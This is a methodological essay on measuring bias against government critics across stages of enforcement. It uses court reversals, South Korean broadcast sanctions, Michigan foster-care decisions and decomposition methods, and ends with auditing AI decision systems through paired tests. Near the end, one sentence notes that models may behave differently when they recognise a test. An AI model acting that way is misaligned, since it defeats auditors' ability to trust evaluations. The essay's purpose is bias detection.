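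Alesina and La Ferrara assume that a trial court imposes a death sentence when the evidence passes some threshold. A court that worries less about wrongly condemning a certain kind of defendant will set a lower threshold for them and make more errors. But minority defendants may also have worse lawyers, so a higher error rate for them than for white defendants wouldn't prove that the court was biased. Alesina and La Ferrara therefore compared defendants of the same race whose victims were of different races. If the trial court was unbiased, higher courts should reverse minority defendants' sentences equally often whether the victim was white or not.

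| Stage and defendant | Reversed, white victim | Reversed, minority victim | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appeal, minority defendant | 37.7% | 34.7% | +3.0 |
| First appeal, white defendant | 37.3% | 39.5% | −2.2 |
| Federal review, minority defendant | 37.5% | 28.4% | +9.1 |
| Federal review, white defendant | 35.8% | 47.1% | −11.3 |

Alesina and La Ferrara conclude that trial courts accepted weaker evidence against minority defendants accused of killing white people. The journal version of their paper (2014) finds this bias only in Southern states, where federal courts reversed 38.7% of minority defendants' sentences when the victim was white and 23.2% when the victim was not.

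The national evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The one-tailed p-values for minority defendants are .10 at the first appeal and .08 at federal review, and two-tailed tests would double them. White defendants help to show whether cases with white victims produce more errors whatever the defendant's race, but only about 17 of the federal cases had a white defendant and no white victim. The contrast between minority and white defendants at federal review is about 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −8 to 49, calculated by combining the reported standard errors. The Southern result for minority defendants is stronger, with a one-tailed p-value of .01.

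The test also depends on whether the higher courts are biased. If they shared the trial courts' bias, they would leave the errors in place, as the biased reviewers did in the example with 40 wrong penalties, and finding no gap would not show that the trials were unbiased. If they had a milder bias in the same direction, the test would understate the bias at trial. The test would overstate that bias only if higher courts made a special effort to help minority defendants convicted of killing white people.

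Alesina and La Ferrara reasoned that liberal judges would be the most likely to attempt a deliberate rescue. But the gap at federal review was 13 points even when Republican presidents had appointed every judge on the panel (one-tailed p = .09). This makes deliberate rescue less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Another objection is that killings across racial lines may be different crimes, with less certain evidence. Most of the recorded circumstances, such as previous convictions or a killing during another violent crime, did not differ in a way that would explain the results. Reversals also depend on the lawyers, because higher courts generally reverse a sentence only for an error that the defence raised at the proper time. In 220 federal cases where the defendant did not complain of ineffective counsel, the gap for minority defendants was 19 points. That helps to address poor representation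 at trial, but lawyers on appeal may still have worked harder on cases with white victims. The police or prosecutors could also have slanted the evidence, in which case the gap would reflect their bias and not the court's.

A similar comparison could test a broadcasting regulator. For each station, a researcher would compare how often courts reverse sanctions over remarks about the governing party with how often they reverse sanctions over remarks about the opposition. If courts reversed the first kind more often for critical stations, but not for friendly ones, the regulator probably accepted weaker grounds for punishing critics of the government. Each station's lawyers and budget would be roughly the same for both kinds of sanction, although stations would still choose which sanctions to appeal.

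### South Korea's broadcasting sanctions

A count of reversals in South Korea comes closer to measuring how critics are treated. Broadcasters won all 30 court cases over sanctions from Ryu Hee-rim's time as chair of the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which reviews broadcast content, as Park Soo-hyung (박수형, 2026) reported in *'류희림 방심위' 법정제재 30건 모두 법원서 패소*. The figures came from the regulator through a Democratic Party lawmaker, according to Edaily's (이데일리) *“류희림 방심위” 법정제재 30건, 모두 취소됐다* (2026). Her party was in opposition when the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), which formally issued the sanctions, punished the broadcasts described below.

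Several of these broadcasts were plainly political criticism. On an MBC radio programme, a panellist called the governing party's departing leader the president's lackey. On a programme from the Korean Christian broadcaster CBS, guests said that the governing party was keeping quiet about the risk posed by the president's wife. The KCC punished CBS for unfairness to a particular party, according to SBS's *CBS '박재홍의 한판승부'에 방통위 제재…항소심도 "취소"*.

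A loss in all 30 cases is far from the even split that Priest and Klein's model predicts for close disputes, and it suggests that many of the sanctions were legally weak. But like the counts of Turkish sanctions, this figure has no comparison group, and it leaves out any sanctions that broadcasters accepted.

The court's reasons affect whether a reversal is evidence of bias. In October 2024 a court annulled a 15 million won fine on MBC's investigative programme *PD Notebook* because only two commissioners had voted, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Cancels Fine Against MBC PD Notebook*. A friendly station fined by two commissioners could have won on the same ground, so this kind of reversal is poor evidence of bias. Park Min-kyung (박민경) reports another MBC case in *법원, '선방위 MBC 제재' 항소심도 기각*. The appeal judges called the remarks broad criticism of politicians and other matters of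 public concern, and held that the programme wasn't an election broadcast. They also held that the sanction would have been an abuse of discretion even if there had been grounds for it. A researcher could check whether the regulator had also treated political talk on friendly stations as election broadcasting.

Some appeals reverse a penalty only in part. Asia Business Daily describes a CBS sanction that the KCC reduced on review from a "warning" to a "caution", before a court sided with CBS. A reversal rate based only on court rulings would leave out the KCC's reduction, but counting that reduction as a full reversal would ignore the caution that remained.

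### How long relief took, and whether the regulator obeyed

The broadcasters waited about two years from the sanction to the ruling on appeal:

| Case | Sanction | Lawsuit | Ruling on appeal | Time from sanction to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBC, remarks of December 2023 | January 2024 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 24 months |
| MBC, remarks of January 2024 | March 2024 | May 2024 | February 2026 | 23 months |
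| CBS, remarks of January 2024 | April 2024 | June 2024 | February 2026 | 22 months |

Temporary relief came sooner. A court suspended the first MBC sanction in April 2024, three months after the regulator's review committee voted for it. The suspension mattered because such sanctions lower a broadcaster's score at licence renewal, according to the Segye Ilbo (세계일보) report *'김기현에 막말' MBC에 방통위 법정제재…2심도 "위법"*. In a different case, a court suspended a 30 million won fine on MBC about three and a half months after the KCC imposed it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Suspends Effectiveness of MBC's 30 Million Won Fine*. A study of delay should therefore record when a court suspended a penalty as well as when a court finally annulled it.

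The regulator's appeals lengthened the wait. In the first MBC case, the court annulled the sanction in May 2025, but the appeal took another eight months. In the CBS case, the appeal judges noted that the regulator's arguments differed little from those it had already lost with. An authority that appeals every loss to critics but none to friends can treat critics worse, even if it eventually obeys every ruling.

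By September 2026 the regulator had cancelled all 30 sanctions and stopped appealing. But by then the Korea Media Communications Commission had replaced the KCC. The new body's leaders had less reason to defend the sanctions, so their compliance is weak evidence of what the KCC would have done.

The same body also chose not to appeal further after losing a case over Unification TV, a channel whose registration the science ministry had cancelled in January 2024. An appeals court found no grounds for the cancellation in June 2026, according to SBS's *방미통위, '통일TV 등록취소' 취소소송 상고 포기…PP 지위 회복*. The channel regained its status in July, three weeks after the ruling and two and a half years after the cancellation. It isn't clear that Unification TV was a critic of the government, so the case is useful mainly for its timing. A researcher who measured compliance only from the date of the ruling would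 find that the body complied promptly and would miss most of the harm.

Even complete compliance may not restore what a broadcaster spent. In *류희림 방심위 제재 소송에 3억8422만 원 들어…방송사 소송비용도 1억922만 원 물어줘*, Moon Sang-yoon (문상윤, 2026) reports that the lawsuits over the 30 sanctions cost the regulator 384 million won, and that it had to pay broadcasters 109 million won towards their legal costs, with costs in 13 cases still unsettled. One regional station, Daejeon MBC, received 4.61 million won. A station that could not afford two years of legal fees might have accepted the sanction, and it would not appear among the 30 reversals.

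## Combining the stages into one account

Results from separate stages can seem to contradict each other. An authority might select critics three times as often as other people, fine them less on average, and lose most of the appeals that critics bring. To combine these results, a researcher needs one measure of the total burden on critics and a way to work out how much of it each stage causes.

### Burden per head

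A convenient measure is the average burden on everyone the authority oversees, including people it never selects. For fines, the researcher sorts violations by severity and adds up the classes:

$$\text{fines per head} = \sum_{\text{classes}} \text{share of group in class} \times \text{share selected} \times \text{average fine}$$

In the critics-and-fines example, where the agency over-selects critics with minor violations and fines critics 50% more, this gives

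$$\text{critics: } (0.1 \times 0.5 \times 150) + (0.4 \times 0.4 \times 15) = 7.5 + 2.4 = 9.9$$

$$\text{others: } (0.1 \times 0.5 \times 100) + (0.4 \times 0.05 \times 10) = 5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2$$

Critics pay 1.90 times as much per head.

Investigation and appeal can be added as further factors, investigation as the share of violations that inspectors find and appeal as the share of each fine that remains after appeal. If appeals cancel half of the comparison group's fines, while critics are too afraid to appeal and pay in full, the figures become 9.9 for critics and 2.6 for the comparison group, a ratio of 3.8.

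Multiplication only works for burdens that fall at the end of the chain. The cost of an inspection that ends without a fine has to be added at the stage where it arises. If every inspection in the example costs the employer 20 in lost time, that adds 4.2 per critic and 1.4 per other employer, raising the totals to 14.1 and 6.6. A day of waiting for a licence can be added the same way if it has a defensible price. If it doesn't, it's better to report days and money separately than to invent a price.

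### Two ways to split the ratio

A researcher without information on severity could still split the ratio of 1.90 by comparing overall selection rates (21% and 7%) and average fines (47 and 74). A researcher who knows the severity of each violation would get a very different split with the same product:

| Split | Selection | Penalty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 3.0 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
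| At equal severity | 1.27 | 1.5 | 1.90 |

The 1.27 comes from applying critics' selection rates but charging ordinary fines, which gives 6.6 per head instead of 5.2.

Only the second split shows where the bias occurs. Suppose the head of the agency orders inspectors to select critics at the ordinary rates. Critics would then pay 50% more in fines than everyone else, whereas the first split's penalty factor of 0.63 implies they would pay 37% less. The first split counts minor and serious cases equally, so it exaggerates how much the extra minor cases add to critics' fines and offsets the error by making the penalties look lenient. Each factor in the second split is the disparity that would remain if the agency corrected the other stage.

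The figure is only 1.27, even though the agency is eight times as likely to pursue a critic over a minor violation, because minor fines are low and the extra cases add little money. Those cases add much more if the inspections themselves count as a burden.

Both groups break the rules equally often in this example. If critics broke them more often, the ratio would include a third factor for the difference in conduct. A researcher could remove that factor by applying the same mix of violations to both groups.

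### Why the parts depend on the order

People usually want to know how much of a gap each stage accounts for, in money or percentage points. The gap here is 4.7 per head, and there are two ways to get from 5.2 to 9.9:

| Fines per head | Ordinary fines | Critics' fines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Critics' selection | 6.6 | 9.9 |

If selection changes first, it accounts for 1.4 of the gap and penalties for the other 3.3. If penalties change first, they account for 2.6 and selection for 2.1. The share due to selection is therefore 30% or 45%, depending on the order.

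The difference of 0.7 comes from the 140 extra cases against critics, each of which brought in 5 more than the ordinary fine. That is 700 in total, or 0.7 for each of the 1,000 critics. It took both biases to produce this money, so the calculation attributes it to whichever stage it changes last.

Economists and demographers know this calculation as the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder method, after Evelyn Kitagawa, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder. If $a$ is the share selected and $b$ the average fine within a class of violations, the gap in fines per violator is

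$$a_c b_c - a_o b_o = (a_c - a_o)\,b_o + a_c\,(b_c - b_o)$$

where $c$ stands for critics and $o$ for others. The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting $a_c b_o$, the fines that critics would pay if the agency selected them as it does now but fined them normally. Adding and subtracting $a_o b_c$ instead gives the other order.

Either order is reasonable, depending on what the agency has already corrected. Correcting only the bias in selection would save critics an average of 2.1 each. If the agency had already corrected the bias in its fines, correcting selection would save them 1.4 each.

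A researcher who needs a single figure for each stage can average over all the possible orders, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. The rule treats the two stages alike and gives 1.75 to selection and 2.95 to penalties, which add up to the gap. But the average is only a convention for sharing out the overlap, because no reform would save critics exactly 1.75.

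The range widens as the number of stages grows. If critics are also too afraid to appeal, as above, the gap is 7.3. Three stages can change in six orders, and selection accounts for between 0.7 and 2.1 of the gap, depending on the order. The averages are 1.34 for selection, 2.24 for penalties and 3.72 for appeals. With five stages there are 120 orders. The average should therefore appear alongside the lowest and highest values.

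Splitting the ratio instead of the gap avoids the problem in this example, but only because the agency raises critics' fines by 50% in both classes of violation. If it doubled their fines for minor violations, the selection factor would be 1.27 or 1.35, depending on the order.

The choice of burden measure can matter more than the choice of order. If each inspection counts as a burden of 20 on the employer, selection becomes the larger part of the gap in either order, accounting for 4.2 to 4.9 of 7.5, even though the agency's behaviour has not changed.

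### Screeners and investigators in Michigan

Baron and colleagues applied this method to real decisions about Black and white children in Michigan's child protection system. Their percentages concern race, but their design is the best available model for estimating how much each of two stages contributes to bias.

A call to the state hotline goes to the available screener who has been waiting longest. Screeners send about 60% of calls to a local office, where investigators take new cases in turn. Neither screeners nor investigators choose their cases, so each person's caseload should resemble those of colleagues on the same shift or in the same area. Baron and colleagues used 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners from 2017 to 2019, and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators from 2008 to 2019. They excluded repeat reports and allegations of sexual abuse because both tend to go to particular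 investigators.

Baron and colleagues used a new investigation within six months as a sign of a child's risk at home. Nobody can observe this for a child in foster care. If a screener's calls never led to foster care, all the children in those calls would stay at home, and their later history would show the average risk for children in all calls, because the queue assigned the calls. No such screener exists, but several come close. Baron and colleagues therefore plotted each screener's placement rate against the later maltreatment rate among children left at home, and extended the line to a placement rate of zero. The estimated risk was 12.9% for Black children and 14.1% for white children. Among children whose cases went forward, the same method gave 15.5% and 17.5%.

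With these averages they could calculate the gap between Black and white children at equal risk for each decision. In addition to the screeners' 5-point gap, investigators placed Black children in foster care 1.7 points more often than white children at equal risk. The raw gap among investigated children was 1.2 points, because the Black children in that group had a lower average risk.

The two gaps combine through the same formula as the fines. For children of a given risk,

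$$\text{placement gap} = \Delta^S \times d_w + \Delta^D \times s_b$$

Here $\Delta^S$ is the screeners' gap, $\Delta^D$ the investigators' gap, $d_w$ the placement rate for investigated white children, and $s_b$ the share of Black children whose calls went forward. For children who would suffer further maltreatment at home, the screeners' gap was 3.8 points and the investigators' gap 5.8 points. Investigators placed 7.6% of the white children in this group, and screeners had forwarded about 63% of the Black ones:

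$$3.8 \times 0.076 + 5.8 \times 0.63 \approx 0.3 + 3.7 = 4.0 \text{ points}$$

The other order multiplies the screeners' gap by the 13.4% placement rate for Black children, which raises the screeners' contribution from 0.3 to 0.5 points. The placement gap for children at no further risk was about half a point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Across all calls, Black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end up in foster care than white children at equal risk, a gap equal to 55% of the average placement rate of 2%. Screeners accounted for 12.5% or 18.6% of this gap, depending on the order in which the two stages are analyzed, and investigators accounted for the rest.

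The 5-point gap contributes much less than the 1.7-point gap because it is a smaller relative difference. Screeners forward 60% of calls, so 5 points is a relative difference of about 8%, while investigators place only 3.4% of the children they see, so 1.7 points is a relative difference of about 50%. Gaps in percentage points can't be ranked across stages that select very different shares of people.

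The gap in Michigan is concentrated among high-risk children, which affects who was harmed. Foster care there appears to benefit children in danger at home, so Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may have failed white children by leaving too many of them in such homes. A fine rarely benefits the person who pays it, but the meaning of a regulator's gap also depends on which employers it affects. A gap among compliant employers means that the regulator is burdening innocent critics. If the gap appears only among rule-breakers, the regulator may be pursuing critics properly and letting other rule-breakers off.

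### The assumptions behind the Michigan estimates

The method depends on the queue spreading cases evenly. Baron and colleagues checked whether the recorded characteristics of children and calls predicted how strict the assigned screener or investigator was, and found no significant relationship.

It also assumes that officials affect the risk at home only by deciding whether to place a child in foster care. An investigator who frightened parents into behaving better would violate this assumption. When Baron and colleagues dropped it and compared children after any such influence, the investigators' gap was between 0.9 and 1.5 points, somewhat smaller but still clearly above zero.

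The measure of risk could also be biased because it relies on new investigations, which require somebody to report the family again. If people report Black families more readily, the data exaggerate Black children's risk and make the unwarranted gap look too small.

*Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) later found a further problem in how officials recorded race. It linked the same cases to school records in which race was self-reported. Investigators had recorded a different race for about 9% of white children and 11% of Black children, often "multiracial" or "other", and researchers usually leave out children in those categories. This hid about 24% of the unwarranted gap in placement decisions. An authority that kept its own list of critics could hide a gap in a similar way, so someone outside the authority should decide who counts as a critic.

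The same paper calculated how to close the gap using an algorithm that recommends placement when predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold by about 4% for white children would equalise treatment among investigated families. A gap would remain among all families reported to the hotline, because screeners had already forwarded more Black children. Closing that gap too would require lowering the threshold by about another 2%.

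A regulator that corrected only its penalties would likewise leave the effect of biased selection in place. If it tried to offset that effect by fining critics less than others for the same violation, the average fine per head would look fair. But lower fines wouldn't compensate compliant critics, who were inspected needlessly and never fined.

### Copying the design for critics

To repeat the study for critics, a researcher would need the authority to record:

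- every complaint or report it received, including those it set aside
- the official who handled each case at each stage, and the rule that assigned it
- a case number that stays the same from the first report to the last appeal
- the outcome at every stage, with dates
- some evidence of conduct for people it did not pursue

The last item is the hardest for a regulator, which learns little about people it doesn't inspect. Michigan left 98% of the reported children at home, so the risk of leaving a child there was unknown only for the other 2%. Even under the most extreme assumptions about those children, the screeners' gap stayed between 4.95 and 5.1 points. A safety agency that inspects only 5% of the employers it receives complaints about would need some officials who send almost every complaint to inspection to learn about the other 95%, and few agencies have the resources for even one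 such official.

Inspecting a random sample of the complaints that officials set aside would be more practical. If officials dismissed 2,000 complaints and inspectors visited 200 of those employers at random, the researcher could estimate how many rule-breakers officials had let go in each group. As with random audits, the sample should oversample critics. If critics made up 1% of a caseload the size of Michigan's, each of the 162 screeners would have handled about 13 of them, and about 40 cases involving critics would have ended in placement.

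The design has an advantage over methods that compare lenient officials with strict ones. It uses differences between officials only to estimate how critics and others behave, then compares how the two groups are treated. If every official followed an order to pursue critics, a gap in treatment would still appear, provided the estimates of conduct were sound.

### Bias inherited from earlier cases

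A decomposition assigns each part of a gap to the stage where it appears in the records, even if that part began at another stage. For example, when a critic pays a higher fine because of a citation from an earlier round of biased inspections, the decomposition counts the whole difference in fines under the penalty stage.

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) proposes separating these cases. Direct discrimination is the effect of group identity itself on a decision, while systemic discrimination affects the decision through discriminatory choices made earlier or elsewhere. If officials apply the rule on past citations evenly, the difference in fines is entirely systemic. The 2025 journal version includes a field experiment that shows how racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring.

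Comparing fines for critics and others with the same conduct, with and without a control for enforcement history, shows how much of the gap comes from past enforcement. Retraining the officials who set fines would not remove that part of the gap, because old citations would still raise critics' fines. The agency would have to stop counting citations from the period of biased inspections.

### The relative rate index

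Few authorities can link individual cases across stages, so a cruder index has been common in US juvenile justice. The Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention (OJJDP), part of the Justice Department, requires states that receive certain federal grants to look for racial and ethnic gaps at each stage from arrest to confinement. OJJDP's *Disproportionate Minority Contact Technical Assistance Manual* (2009) sets out the method. The number of events at one stage is divided by the number at the stage before, separately for each group, and the minority rate is then divided by the white rate:

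$$\text{index} = \frac{(\text{events at this stage} / \text{events at previous stage})_{\text{minority}}}{(\text{events at this stage} / \text{events at previous stage})_{\text{white}}}$$

An index of 1 means equal rates. OJJDP's *Measuring Disparity* reports that in 2020 courts received 36.2 delinquency referrals per 1,000 Black youths and 12.9 per 1,000 white youths, a ratio of 2.8. Referrals should be divided by arrests, but national arrest figures did not identify Hispanic youths, so the calculation used population instead. OJJDP warns that the ratio shows a disparity but not whether racial bias caused it.

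The index replaced an older one that compared each group's share of cases at every stage with its share of the population. Censuses often undercount minorities, which distorted the older index at every stage but affects only the first stage of the newer one. The newer index also works with separate totals from the police, the courts and the prisons, which makes it useful for a regulator with poor records.

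The weakness lies in the denominator, which biased selection can distort just as it distorts police records. Suppose the agency in the fines example also suspends the licence of every serious violator it catches, critic or not, and never suspends anyone for a minor violation:

| | Critics | Comparison group | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per employer | 21% | 7% | 3.0 |
| Suspensions per case | 24% | 71% | 0.33 |
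| Suspensions per employer | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |

The officials who suspend licences treat everyone alike, although the low index in the second row makes them look very lenient with critics. The index is low only because earlier officials sent them so many minor cases against critics. Multiplying the first two indexes gives 1.0, which correctly shows that critics are no more likely than others to lose a licence. Anyone who publishes the index for each stage should therefore publish the running product too, although it can't adjust for differences in conduct.

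OJJDP also acknowledges that the index is limited because it counts events rather than tracking people. Its manual prefers to count a youth arrested four times as four arrests. A regulator that inspected one critic twelve times would produce the same index as one that inspected twelve critics once each, though the first pattern looks more like a vendetta. The manual also calculates the index only for groups that make up at least 1% of the youth population, and critics could easily fall below that threshold. It calls the index a first step that points to areas for closer examination, and a study of critics should use it for little more than that.

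### Unobserved differences across successive stages

Sorting cases by severity would have corrected the suspension example. But officials often respond to things that aren't in any record, such as how convincing a witness sounded, and these can distort estimates of how much each stage contributes to the overall disparity.

Sociologists ran into this problem when studying schooling. Robert Mare's model treats education as a series of steps, such as finishing high school and then entering college, and estimates how much family background matters at each one. Studies in many countries found that it mattered less at later steps. Cameron and Heckman (1998), in *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, argued that this interpretation depends on arbitrary assumptions about how unobserved factors are distributed.

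Holm and Jæger (2008), in *Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models*, explain how the pattern can arise even when background matters equally at every step. Children of educated parents tend to finish high school whatever their ability, while children of less educated parents mostly need unusual ability or motivation to finish. Among those who finish, the children of less educated parents are therefore more able on average, which offsets some of their disadvantage at the next step. A researcher who can't observe ability will conclude that background has lost some of its influence.

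Something similar happens when an authority selects critics on weaker evidence. Suppose it receives reports about 1,000 critics and 1,000 non-critics. The evidence is strong in half of each group's cases, but nobody records which ones. Officials select 80% of non-critics when the evidence is strong and 10% when it is weak. For critics, the rates are 90% and 20%. A second set of officials then decides which of the selected people to penalise, using the same rates for each group and strength of evidence.

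| | Critics | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, strong evidence | 450 | 400 |
| Selected, weak evidence | 100 | 50 |
| Share selected | 55% | 45% |
| Penalised, strong evidence | 405 | 320 |
| Penalised, weak evidence | 20 | 5 |
| Share of selected cases penalised | 77% | 72% |
| Share of all reported people penalised | 42.5% | 32.5% |

The gap at selection is correctly measured at 10 points, but the gap at the penalty stage appears to be only 5, because weak cases make up a larger share of the critics' selected cases (18% against 11%). A decomposition based on these records would attribute 72% to 77% of the total gap to selection. If the researcher could separate strong cases from weak ones, selection's share would be 45% to 55%. The total of 10 points is correct either way, because the two groups started out alike. Such hidden differences distort the division between stages more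 than the total.

Logit and probit models, which researchers often use for yes-or-no decisions, can exaggerate bias at later stages. These models measure an effect relative to the spread of the unobserved factors, so a smaller spread makes the same bias look larger. Selection can reduce that spread because the remaining cases tend to have more similar strength of evidence. Holm and Jæger note that researchers usually can't tell how much of the distortion comes from this scaling effect and how much from selection.

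A more elaborate model doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. When Holm and Jæger analysed data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands without assumptions about the unobserved factors, the data were equally consistent with a shrinking effect of family background and a constant one. They then fitted a model that allows the unobserved factors at the two steps to be related, but the samples from single countries were too small to estimate that relationship well. The effect came out roughly constant only when they pooled three countries and used the differences in how many students passed each step. *Values and limitations of statistical models*, a review, concludes that every statistical solution needs additional data or additional assumptions.

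For a regulator, the additional data could be something that affects whether it selects a case but is unrelated to the evidence, such as how many inspectors were on leave when the complaint arrived. When many inspectors are away, officials presumably select only the strongest cases. Researchers could compare the penalties in those cases with the penalties in cases selected when few inspectors are away.

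A more direct solution would be to draw a random sample of all the reports, including those the selectors dropped, and give the files to the officials who set penalties without telling them which cases are live. Their decisions in the dropped cases would affect no one. In the example, these officials would penalise 55% of the critics and 45% of the others, showing the full 10-point bias at the penalty stage.

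## Testing each stage when an AI system decides

Human officials would need a great deal of time to decide thousands of dropped files for research. If an AI system makes the decisions, a researcher can run copies of the files through it without affecting anyone. The researcher can then test every stage directly, provided the agency keeps the right records.

### What the system should log

An agency that uses AI to select cases can easily record the files it passed over, because the system has to read a file before it can reject it. A useful log would contain:

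- every file the system considered, including those it didn't open, with its score and the cut-off at the time
- the exact text the system received, including its instructions
- the version and settings of the model
- the output at each stage
- every change a human official made to that output, and why

The first item supplies the denominator that was missing in *Wayte* and in the IRS queue. The instructions matter because they can make the same model harsher. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 language models playing jurors with different political views. The ideology given to the juror strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Wu varied the juror's politics, not the defendant's, so the result isn't evidence of bias against critics. But it means that an auditor who has the model without its instructions can't reproduce its decisions.

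Automation also removes the differences between officials that researchers have relied on. In US asylum cases, the most important moment is often when a clerk randomly assigns the application to an official, according to earlier research reviewed in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026). Random assignment lets researchers compare strict officials with lenient ones, as Baron and colleagues did in Michigan. Researchers can't make that comparison if copies of one model decide every case.

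An agency can create the variation deliberately by sending a random share of files to human officials or to a different model. It can also investigate a random sample of low-scoring files to see how many violations the system misses in each group, much as random audits did for the tax-audit algorithm.

### Running the same file twice

A paired test runs one case file through the system twice, changing only whether the subject is a critic. Tamkin and co-authors (2023) used this method to look for demographic discrimination in language models' decisions. One version of a roofing contractor's file might say that the owner published an article attacking the safety agency. The other should say that the owner published an article about something harmless, such as slate. If the second version mentioned no article, any difference between the two decisions might be a reaction to publicity rather than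 criticism.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 files this way. The system opens 60 of them in both versions, 30 only when the subject is a critic, 10 only when the subject is not, and 900 in neither version. It therefore opens 9% of the files when the subject is a critic and 7% when the subject is not.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no decisions, uses only the 40 files where the decision changed. If criticism made no difference, about 20 of them should have gone each way:

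$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10 \qquad p \approx .002$$

Chance would produce a split this uneven about twice in a thousand tests. The estimated gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. If the researcher had compared 1,000 real critics with 1,000 other people and found the same rates of 9% and 7%, the p-value would have been about .10, because the two groups' files would also have differed in other ways. Paired tests also avoid the shortage of critics that limited the earlier methods, because the researcher can edit any file to make its subject a critic.

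### Separating bias from randomness

The 10 files that the system opened only for non-critics don't necessarily mean that it sometimes favours critics. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording can alter a decision for no good reason.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), Colin Priest measured how often this happens with complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest people of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the person should receive money, some other remedy or nothing. In the final test, on 1,000 complaints, the groups' chances of receiving money differed by at most 0.5 percentage points. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions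 about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

In the worked example, 4% of the decisions changed, which is within that range. The evidence of bias is therefore the 30 to 10 split, not the total of 40. With a 20 to 20 split, the system would be unreliable but would show no bias against critics overall. Priest recommends reporting the two problems separately, because a person who loses money through a random change of wording has a grievance even if every group suffers equally.

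To measure the randomness, the researcher can run each unchanged file several times. Repetition also improves the main test. If the system opens a certain file in 30% of runs for a critic and 20% for anyone else, one run of each version usually won't show the difference, but a few hundred probably would.

A researcher who finds no gap should check that the test could have found one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only names that suggested the applicant's race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. To see how small a bias they could detect, they added known biases to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but they measured one of 0.10 as 0.08 with a confidence interval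 that included zero, so the test could rule out large biases better than small ones.

Applicants who appeared first in a list also ranked slightly higher, and this effect was at least comparable to any effect of race or gender. An agency that asks a model to rank a batch of complaints should shuffle them, since otherwise the effect of a critic's place in the list could be mistaken for bias or hide it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results on an obvious test are weak evidence about real cases.

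A test that finds no bias applies only to the version tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent paired résumés to 14 models and found that the only 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. The direction of the bias changed in later generations. The study concerns race, but a regulator has the same reason to repeat its tests for bias against critics whenever the model or its instructions change.

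### When the file doesn't mention criticism

Deleting every mention of criticism from a file may not stop a model from responding to that criticism, because the file may still contain clues, such as letters written in a campaigner's style or membership of an association known for attacking the agency. Stating an author's nationality can bias how language models assess a text, according to the University of Zurich's description of research by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale.

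A paired test that changes only an explicit statement such as "the owner has criticised this agency" would miss this kind of inference. The researcher also needs pairs that signal criticism only indirectly. To test writing style, the researcher could adapt Priest's method by rewriting a neutral letter the way the agency's critics write, while keeping the facts the same. To test associations, the researcher could replace membership of a trade group that criticises the agency with membership of a similar-sized group that does not.

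Rewriting can introduce errors. Priest used two other language models to compare a sample of rewrites with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for a factual change that could reasonably affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%. Decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither model flagged, so factual changes don't explain all of the instability. A study of critics would need a similar check, because a rewrite that changed "I fixed the ladder" to "I dealt with the ladder" might deserve a different decision.

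One possible remedy is to rewrite every letter in the same plain style before the system decides. In Priest's study, this reduced one model's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%. However, it reversed two of another system's gaps, and it did not make individual decisions more stable. An agency would have to test the remedy on its own system before relying on it.

### One stage or the whole process

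A researcher can change a subject's critic status at one stage and keep earlier results fixed, or change it at the start and let the change affect every stage. The two tests can give very different results.

Suppose the system in the worked example opens 90 critics' files and 70 of the others. A second step then writes an investigation report, and it overstates violations by critics so that they appear to deserve an average fine of 1,200 instead of 1,000. A third step sets the fine exactly as the report implies. If the researcher gives the third step the same report twice and changes only the critic status, the fine doesn't change. But if the researcher changes the status at the start, the average cost per file rises from 70 to 108:

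$$\frac{70 \times 1{,}000}{1{,}000} = 70 \qquad \frac{90 \times 1{,}200}{1{,}000} = 108$$

The first test correctly shows that the third step needs no repair, and the second shows that being a critic raises the average cost by 54%.

With an AI system, the researcher can also run mixed tests, such as presenting the subject as a critic during selection and as anyone else in later stages. Four stages give 16 combinations, and the researcher can test them all instead of estimating their results from past cases. Doing so measures the overlap between stages directly, though that overlap still complicates a decomposition.

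Some of the effect that runs through earlier stages may be legitimate. *PopResume* (2026) separates differences in AI hiring decisions that come from job-relevant qualifications from those that come from stand-ins for a protected characteristic. In enforcement, a real previous violation is comparable to a qualification and can justify a higher fine, but a violation that the system recorded only because the subject was a critic is comparable to a stand-in.

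The full test works best when the whole case consists of documents, as with a tax return or a visa application. If the system opens a factory's file only in the critic version, the next step will have no inspection report to use. The researcher would have to send an inspector or make up a report, and a made-up report might lack the bias that a real inspection would add.

### Fair stages that combine badly

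Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento showed in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that decision rules which are each fair alone can be unfair in combination. Imagine a system with two checks that sanctions people only if both flag them. Each check flags 20% of critics and 20% of everyone else, so a separate test of either would find no gap. Among other people, the two checks make unrelated mistakes and both flag only 4%. Among critics, both checks react to an angry tone and always flag the same files, so both flag 20%:

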